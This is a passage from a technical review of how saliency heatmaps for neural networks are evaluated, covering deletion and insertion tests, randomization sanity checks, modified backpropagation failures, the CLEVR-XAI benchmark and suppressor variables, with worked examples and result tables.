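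Their explanation is plausible. Removing pixels in random order scatters the damage over the whole image, while following Grad-CAM's ranking removes one connected area. The comparison in both studies therefore tests the shape of the removed area as well as its position. The difference in shape could have lowered Grad-CAM's score on the leaves even if it marked the right tissue. A fairer control would remove a patch of the same shape from a random place, similar to Gu and colleagues' comparison with randomly placed patches.

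The preferred measures also have weaknesses. On the leaves, insertion separated the heatmaps from the random order by only 0.02 to 0.03. The confidence drop is how far the prediction falls when the image is multiplied by the heatmap. A heatmap with high values almost everywhere leaves the image nearly intact, so it would score very well while explaining nothing. Grad-CAM's broader heatmaps produced smaller drops than those of Grad-CAM++ in both studies, with 54% against 97% for hand signs and 42% against 62% for crops. Mandal and colleagues also chose between the measures after seeing the results, which weakens the support from the favourable ones.

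The deletion and insertion tests probably replaced missing pixels differently, as Petsiuk and colleagues' original tests did, although both studies mention only a blurred baseline. If the replacement were the same, an image that had lost a random 30% of its pixels would be the same kind of image as one that had regained a random 70%, so a random order should have the same average over the whole of either test. The reported averages for random deletion and insertion are 0.211 and 0.605 for hand signs, and 0.225 and 0.902 for crops. A reader trying to repeat the deletion test would therefore not know what to put in place of the deleted pixels.

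### Heatmaps trained to pass the test

Once researchers agree on a score, they can optimise for it directly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a separate network, the explainer, to draw heatmaps with low deletion and high insertion scores. The main difficulty is sorting the pixels, because a slight change in one pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged and gives the explainer no gradient to learn from. They replaced the sort with a smooth approximation, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, so that the explainer can learn from the classifier's response to the altered images.

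On a vision transformer, the explainer reached a deletion score of 0.138, compared with 0.142 for the best competing method and 0.186 for Integrated Gradients. Its insertion score of 0.611 was below the best competitor's 0.638. Three further training steps on each test image improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649. These steps optimise the same quantities that the evaluation then reports for that image, so the improvement shows that the optimisation works but is poor evidence that the heatmap became more accurate in any other sense.

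Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained at the level of single pixels could exploit fine-grained artifacts and weaknesses specific to the classifier's architecture. It could then learn which small changes break the classifier instead of which parts of the picture the classifier uses. To make this harder, they rank square regions whose size and position vary during training, and they penalise isolated peaks. These precautions also push the heatmaps towards smooth, compact shapes, whether or not the classifier's evidence has that shape. Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxy measures that depend on the reference image, and they average their results over black, grey and blurred references.

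Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on the same curves, and they acknowledge in their title that the method is for people who accept this definition of faithfulness. For each training example, Ra-NEM draws a random number k, keeps only the k highest-ranked pixels, and rewards rankings that preserve the original prediction. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. Its insertion score minus deletion score averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for the plain gradient. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Training directly on the measure evidently doesn't guarantee the best score, because the explainer has to predict a good ranking for each new image without testing it.

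With Ra-NEM, less of the image also had to be replaced before the predicted class changed. For ResNet50, the share was 16.8%, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This is useful supporting evidence, but it also depends on how a classifier responds to replaced pixels, so it shares the main weakness of the curves.

Sometimes no single ranking is best throughout the test, so even a perfect optimiser can't find one. For example, suppose f = max(0.6c, ab), all three features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The best single feature to keep is c, which gives an output of 0.6, but the best two are a and b, which give an output of 1. No ranking can put c first and also have a and b as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking identifies the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, and they accept that many real models don't meet this condition.

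### LRP rules chosen by the test

LRP has no training stage of its own, but its user has to choose the rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose them using a perturbation test, for models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. They used Blücher and colleagues' measure, the difference between the two orders of removal. The table shows this difference for three models, and higher values are better.

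| Method | C2S (Pythia-410M) | C2S (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights held fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They used these results to choose LRP over the other methods, then used the same test to choose the LRP rules for each model. The AttnLRP rules did best on two models, and holding the attention weights fixed did best on the third. This is consistent with the two approaches' mixed results on BERT. Integrated Gradients nearly matched LRP on the first model but did much worse than a random order on scGPT, so a good result on one network is only weak evidence that a method will work on another.

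When LRP rules are chosen for their high score on a removal test, that score is not independent evidence for them. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so a fair estimate would need cells that were not used to choose the rules.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide some further evidence from another task, predicting how cells respond to a change in one gene. Swapping the two attention rules hardly changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the analysis. They also switched off the input that identifies the changed gene, and the resulting changes in the output agreed well with the relevance LRP had assigned to that input, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Like AOPC, this comparison relies on a removal, but it uses the size of the relevance as well as its rank within one input.

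A good deletion score shows that replacing the top-ranked features with that particular filling quickly lowers the network's output. It comes close to showing which parts of an image to cover in order to change a prediction. It is weaker evidence that the network used those features in the intact image, because the filling may have caused the drop, and a low-ranked feature may have supported the output as much as one that the test removed first. If a method was trained or selected on the test, researchers need other evidence, such as results on a model built to use a known feature.

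## Does the heatmap change when the model's weights do?

A randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random values and checks whether the heatmap for the same image changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the test because a heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone debug the trained one. The test avoids the damaged images that a perturbation test feeds to the network, but it compares the trained network with one that nobody would use.

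### Three ways to erase what a network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues used three procedures:

1. Cascading randomization: give the layer nearest the output random weights, then the next layer down as well, and continue to the input, drawing a new heatmap at every stage.
2. Independent randomization: give a single layer random weights and leave the others as trained.
3. Label randomization: shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

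"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. It also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing. When trained on shuffled labels, the small networks reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

They compared heatmaps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared histograms of the heatmaps' local gradients. All four measures were close to zero when a heatmap was compared with random noise.

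| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Heatmap changes but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, also failed the weight test. Randomizing one layer at a time gave much the same results.

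Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are harder to classify. On Inception v3, the correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird in the photograph remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. This is because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a pure white digit on black fills a fifth of an image, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, standing in for the gradients of two networks. Both products are zero on the background and nonzero on the digit. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, the rank correlation between the products is zero, but it rises to about 0.98 when we take absolute values.

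Whether Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test therefore depends on whether the user displays signed scores or absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that it passes with signed scores, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). But a user who sees only absolute values could still mistake a heatmap from a random network for a real explanation.

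### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to heatmaps from guided backpropagation. The edge detector would outline a bird the same way whatever the network predicted, but someone who knows the network predicted "bird" is likely to take the outline as the basis for that prediction.

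A convolutional network's heatmap can also show edges when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter with the weights 1, −3, 1. The filter's output is positive only when it is centered on the third pixel, where it is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so only that position contributes to the derivatives. The derivatives for the six pixels are 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, which are nonzero only around the edge. With other weights, a flat area might get a nonzero derivative, but it would be the same throughout the area, and the edge would still stand out.

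### How positive matrices lose the class

Sixt and colleagues applied the tests to a wider range of modified backpropagation methods, which replace the gradient's backward rules with different ones. Most of the methods failed. The failure is easiest to explain for LRP's positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0).

Under this rule, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. Leaving out the common factor of 1/3, the matrices for one, two and three layers are

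M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]
M² = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]
M³ = [[14, 13], [13, 14]]

The first column shows how relevance is spread at the bottom if all of it starts at the first neuron, and the second column shows the same for the second neuron. The ratio within the first column goes from 2:1 to 5:4 to 14:13, and the ratio within the second goes from 1:2 to 4:5 to 13:14. Both approach 1:1. If the two starting neurons stand for two classes, their heatmaps become almost the same, and after ten layers the shares differ by less than 0.002 percentage points.

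As the columns become closer to parallel, the product approaches rank 1, and a different starting point can change only the heatmap's strength or sign. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference in strength.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit. The proof excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. The columns of a non-negative matrix all lie within one quadrant, and each multiplication mixes them and narrows the angle between them. Real networks have a finite number of layers, but in simulations the columns converged exponentially fast. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each step mixes only nearby positions.

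Negative entries can prevent the convergence. For example, the columns of [[1, −1], [1, 1]] are at right angles, and so are the columns of all its powers. But negative entries don't guarantee that the starting point will matter, so Sixt and colleagues measured its effect directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the earlier example of convergence, two vectors that start at different neurons have similarities of 0.80, 0.976 and 0.997 after one, two and three layers.

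They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule (ε = 0) | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even with six layers |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges to at least 0.99 |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
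| PatternAttribution | Converges more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Converge to at least 0.99 |

PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a data-based estimate of the signal the neuron responds to. The basic rule avoids this insensitivity to the model's weights because on a ReLU network it equals gradient × input. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion also avoid it, because they don't change the backward rules in this way.

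The results for DeepLIFT are good evidence for the explanation. The version that Sixt and colleagues studied handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other as it passes relevance back toward the input. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

The problem also appears without randomization. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. In a larger comparison of heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

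The composites that many LRP users prefer solve only part of the problem. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers, the heatmap does respond to the top weights. But the relevance starts to converge once it enters the convolutional layers, where the composite uses the alpha-beta rule. The class can still strengthen or weaken a broad area of the heatmap, but it hardly affects the details within it. On ResNet-50, the heatmap as a whole still converged with the composite. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter for some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are predictive and the scan contains no evidence for a competing class.

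### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero as it passes them back through the network, so its backward pass is not a simple product of matrices. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

The argument starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer. A filter is active on a patch of the image only if its weights point roughly the same way as the patch. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters are active on it, two with the weights (1, 1) and two with (1, −1). In each pair, one filter receives a backward signal of 1 and the other −1. The gradient is the sum of each filter's weights multiplied by its signal, which is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative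 signals and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the strength.

With many random filters, the average of the remaining weights points in the direction of the patch, whichever class the user chose. The ordinary gradient gives random noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand examples to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. A fully connected network needs far more neurons, because each one has to match the whole image. One with 70,000 hidden neurons still gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

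Deconvolution gives noise in the simplest network, but it also reconstructs the image when the network has max-pooling layers, which pass the backward signal mainly to filters that were active on the patch.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. The early filters respond mostly to edges, so smooth patches disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues combined trained and random layers of VGG-16 to find out which layers affected the heatmap. When all the convolutional layers were trained, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

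They also made a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution heatmaps hardly changed.

These results partly correct the original report. Adebayo and colleagues wrote that guided backpropagation's heatmaps did not change however much of the network they randomized. Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in the original code had kept the heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the heatmaps do change at that stage, which is consistent with the experiments on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the convolutional weights but largely ignores the layers that turn the convolutional output into a class, which is still a serious failure for a method meant to explain a classification.

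### When both networks should highlight the same thing

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide the test's outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for the trained network has to highlight it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two heatmaps would then be similar even if the method described both networks faithfully. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object near the centre, could have a milder form of the same problem.

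They designed tasks in which the two networks ought to differ:

- Half of the digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to recognise which ones.
- Each image contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learns to name the digit, and another learns to name the added shape.
- Each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first of two groups of classes determines the label.

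On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. In the joined photographs, it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

The conclusion is too strong. Each task compares networks that differ in their convolutional layers as well as near the output, and Nie and colleagues' work already implies that guided backpropagation should respond to differences in the convolutional layers. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn filters that don't respond to them. A more demanding test would give two networks the same convolutional layers and different final layers. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example heatmaps, tested only two methods, and did not examine label randomization,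 but their objection to MNIST is sound.

The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on networks that find and label objects. They judged by eye how much the heatmaps changed and gave each method a score out of 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1, while both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

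EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to alter, so the method becomes the ordinary gradient, which explains its high score. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM. The scoring covered only 15 detections, and the paper is inconsistent about the threshold. It describes guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad as failing on Faster R-CNN, but elsewhere reports that every method passed.

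### Noise passes, and some activations survive

Binder and colleagues noticed that the two main kinds of test give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on cascading randomization, but they clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in a removal test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Most of these researchers had helped introduce LRP and so had an interest in defending it, but their two main arguments can be checked independently.

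One argument concerns the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If a method drew fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM. The method would get an excellent score without looking at the network. Noisy gradients benefit from the same effect, so a low SSIM can't distinguish a heatmap that follows the weights from one that is merely unstable.

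The other argument is that cascading randomization leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's surface, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they randomized all but the lower layers of VGG-16. The lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, while outlines of the fish and facial features remained visible.

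Large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomized, so the same parts of the image are still likely to dominate. For example, a neuron with random weights might receive input from two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations ten times as high as the other. If the strong group makes a positive contribution, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

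Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. LRP's heatmap also stayed nearly the same, which was correct in this case. When they separated the heatmap's two parts, they found that the relevance passing through the randomized layer had changed, but the larger share passing through the skip connection had not.

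These arguments show that the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods, but they don't answer the findings on class. The heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" came from the same trained network with the same activations, and only the class differed. A good result on the removal test doesn't answer those findings either. If a heatmap marks every strong outline in a photograph with one object, removing the marked areas can lower the score quickly, even if the heatmap would mark the same outlines for any class.

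Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the features the network still responds to and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but they admit that both refinements are hard to define for networks in general. Randomizing from the input upwards might also be more informative, because it removes the strong activations at their source. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reports that other researchers have proposed averaging over samples to reduce the effect of noise.

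### Information instead of scores

Zheng and colleagues offer one explanation of why guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP's positive-only rule can produce heatmaps that resemble the input image. These methods discard negative terms as they work back from the output to the input, which leaves a sum of the weights of active neurons. Those weights point towards the input that activated the neurons, so in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction, the sum approximates the image. This extends the analysis of guided backpropagation to other methods and to weights that don't follow a Gaussian distribution. On VGG-16, applying such a rule to more layers made the heatmap more similar to the image, and more so with random weights than with trained ones.

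On this view, randomizing the top layers has little effect because random weights also produce the alignment. To test this against the rank-1 explanation, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the top weights instead of randomizing them. The heatmaps lost much more of their content. Zheng and colleagues take the rank-1 theory to predict that no change at the top would affect the heatmaps. The test isn't decisive, though, because deleting nearly all the connections can create the columns of zeros and right angles that the rank-1 theorem excludes. Still, guided backpropagation doesn't multiply non-negative matrices, so the rank-1 theorem can't explain its failure and a broader account is useful.

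They also question the role of large activations. They drew separate heatmaps from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and from the weakest 10% that were above zero. The two heatmaps differed when started from a low layer but were practically the same when started from a high one, so large activations are not necessary for the heatmap to keep its structure.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show the input information used in a decision, and that users shouldn't read them as importance scores for pixels. To support this, they fed guided-backpropagation heatmaps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images. When the classifier responded to the heatmap much as it had to the original image, its original prediction was more likely to be correct.

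The phrase "used in a decision" is stronger than the evidence supports. When a heatmap partly redraws the picture, the network will often respond to it much as it does to the picture, because the two look alike. The theory shows that the heatmap reflects what the active neurons respond to, and some of that information may have no effect on the chosen class. The heatmap is therefore useful for seeing what a network has filtered out, such as the background, but less useful for learning why it chose "cat" over "dog".

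### What a pass and a failure establish

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats passing the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing shows at most that something in the heatmap varies with the weights, and fresh random noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized its vision transformer, found little similarity between the old and new heatmaps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

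Researchers can also design methods to pass the weight test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and LRP so that their heatmaps lost much more of the bird's outline under cascading randomization. This removes a misleading feature of the original methods, but losing the outline isn't evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) has somewhat better support, since its heatmaps passed both the weight test and ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the model.

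A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but only if the heatmap should have changed. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that one failed test doesn't prove a method is insensitive to weights in general, because the network's design may produce plausible heatmaps for that task. Before blaming the method, a researcher should check that randomization changed the output, that the two networks could be expected to rely on different parts of the image, and that taking absolute values didn't hide the change.

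Comparing two classes in the same trained network avoids most of these complications. If a network uses different pixels to score "cat" and "dog" but the method returns the same heatmap for both, that heatmap can't show why the network scored one class higher. Anyone can run this comparison on their own model without randomizing weights or retraining.

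## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

Removal and randomization tests evaluate a heatmap without a correct one to compare it with. Researchers who build their own data can choose which features contain the answer and then check whether a heatmap marks them, as Shah and colleagues did when they put a digit in one of two blocks. This test leaves the images and the trained network unchanged, so off-manifold inputs and random weights don't complicate the result. Its weakness is that researchers control only where the information is. During training, the network may learn to ignore informative features or use uninformative ones.

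### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface. Each object has a random position, colour, size, material and shape. One simple question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends only on the sphere, so the mask of its pixels serves as the correct heatmap. A question about another object in the same scene has a different mask, so a method that always outlines every object will do badly.

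The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparisons or relative positions. Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, in which convolutional layers turn the scene into a grid of features and a recurrent network turns the question into a vector. The model attaches this vector to every pair of grid positions, processes each pair, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

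They scored the heatmaps with two measures:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total score that lies inside the mask.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

Suppose the object covers one pixel with a score of 3, and nine background pixels score 1 each. Mass accuracy is 3/12 = 0.25, but rank accuracy is 1. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises mass accuracy to 9/18 = 0.5.

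The table gives average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large targets have masks of more than 1,000 pixels. The last column counts a score on any object as correct.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Mass accuracy, any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only rule with box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
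| LRP, positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP did best, but the choice of rule mattered. The most successful combination of rules was the one recommended under deep Taylor decomposition, while using the epsilon rule in every layer gave very poor results. Sensitivity analysis was far behind on average but did better than Integrated Gradients on large targets. Grad-CAM works on a grid of 8 × 8 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, so its low score must be partly due to its coarse resolution.

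Arras and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the best, which they chose using the same questions and masks. A user without masks can't tune a method this way. With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures. Its figures in the table come from a baseline of the average colour of the training scenes, which is close to the grey of the background. Because the method multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, this choice pushes the background's scores towards zero whatever the network has learned, which probably accounts for part of the 0.97 in the last column. SmoothGrad would also have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy if they had kept to its recommended noise level and used no more than 100 samples.

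### Does the network use only the target?

To check that the masks were right, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores of the best methods hardly changed. For example, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for colour questions and 0.85 overall. They concluded that the network focuses mainly on the target object for every type of question. But this argument is circular, because it uses heatmaps to confirm the masks meant to test the heatmaps.

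The network's accuracy is better evidence. There are only two materials, assigned at random, so a network that ignored the sphere would name its material correctly about half the time. The network must therefore use the sphere, but its accuracy doesn't show that it ignores everything else. It may also process the other objects to rule them out. An object's shadow can reveal its shape too, and Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave shadows out.

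This uncertainty affects the comparison between methods. For complex questions, the strictest mask contains only the objects the question singles out, such as "the grey cube". A broader mask contains every object selected at any step in finding the answer. LRP beats Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy by 0.82 to 0.67 with the strict mask, but only by 0.91 to 0.87 with the broad one. If the network uses the intermediate objects, much of LRP's lead disappears. A more direct check would be to repaint or delete those objects and see whether the score for the answer changes. Computer-generated scenes make this possible without leaving unnatural patches.

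### The same heatmap for a wrong answer

These results conflict with the randomization tests, in which Grad-CAM did well and guided backpropagation did badly. They also seem to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that heatmaps from LRP's positive-only rule hardly depend on a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that this problem might matter mainly in very deep networks, since theirs had 12 layers, but Sixt and colleagues had already measured it in a network with six layers.

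Sixt and Landgraf tested the suggestion by training their own Relation Network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on the original CLEVR questions. They then used the positive-only rule to draw 1,000 sets of three heatmaps: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as another shape), and one for the correct answer to a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted region, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

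Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's design. The question vector enters before the final layers, where it changes the activations at every pair of positions. Positions that match the question become more active and so receive more relevance. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object even if it does not depend on the layers that turn this information into an answer. They argue that retraining those layers for a new task would not change the heatmap.

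The benchmark couldn't have revealed this problem. Its mask depends on the question and not on the answer being explained, so a heatmap that does the same can get a perfect score. Heatmaps for different answers should be somewhat similar, since the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" lie on the same object, but the scores within the object should still differ. The reproduction therefore doesn't challenge LRP's localisation scores, but it disputes what they prove about its faithfulness.

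### An uninformative feature that a model needs

The CLEVR-XAI masks count any score on an uninformative feature as an error, but an accurate model may need such features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example with two features:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal to predict and d is an independent disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weight on x₂ is −1, equal in magnitude to its weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no information about s. If s and d have equal variance, x₁ alone explains half the variance of s, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

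Such features are common in real data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting for the patient's age.

The table shows the scores of x₁ and x₂ for two inputs with s = 2. The model's output is 2 in both cases. The last two methods use the training data as well as the model, and their scores are for the case where s and d each have a variance of 1.

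| Method | d = 5, input (7, 5) | d = −5, input (−3, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared derivatives | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input, LRP with ε = 0, Integrated Gradients from zero | 7, −5 | −3, 5 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Pattern | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Sensitivity analysis assigns equal importance to the two features. The positive-only rule seems to solve the problem for the first input, but for the second it attributes the whole output to the suppressor, x₂, because x₂ makes the only positive contribution.

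### From weights to patterns

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trace the remedy to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others about linear models in brain imaging. That paper distinguished a model's weights, which describe how to extract a signal from the features, from the signal's pattern, which describes how strongly it appears in each feature. A brain researcher who wants to know where a signal occurs needs the pattern. For a linear model with weights w, it is proportional to

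a = Cov(x) · w

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. In the example, if s and d each have a variance of 1, then

[[2, 1], [1, 1]] · [1, −1] = [1, 0]

and the suppressor gets a score of zero. This works because the model removes the disturbance completely. The less accurate model x₁ − 0.5x₂ outputs s + 0.5d, and its pattern is [1.5, 0.5]. The suppressor now has a positive score because some of the disturbance remains in the output.

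In 2018, Kindermans and others extended the idea to deep networks with two methods that estimate a pattern for every neuron from the training data. PatternNet passes these patterns back through the network in place of the weights. For a linear model, it gives the pattern above.

PatternAttribution uses the pattern to choose the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. From the input (7, 5), it moves along the pattern (1, 0) until the output is zero at (5, 5). This root point is the same measurement with the signal removed and the disturbance left in. LRP's basic rule compares the input with (0, 0), where the disturbance is gone too, so x₂ gets a score for cancelling the disturbance. The choice of reference point therefore determines whether the suppressor, x₂, appears in the heatmap.

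### A benchmark with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images to test how methods handle suppressors. The signal, which distinguishes two classes, appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner is a suppressor because it contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. All pixels also contain correlated noise.

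The experiment used 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with linear classifiers trained on 800 images from each set. At the highest strength, the signal had a weight of 0.08 and the disturbance and noise had weights of 0.46 each, but the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel would score higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

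| Method | Result at the highest signal strength |
|---|---|
| Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Close to 1 |
| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME | About 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | About 0.6 |

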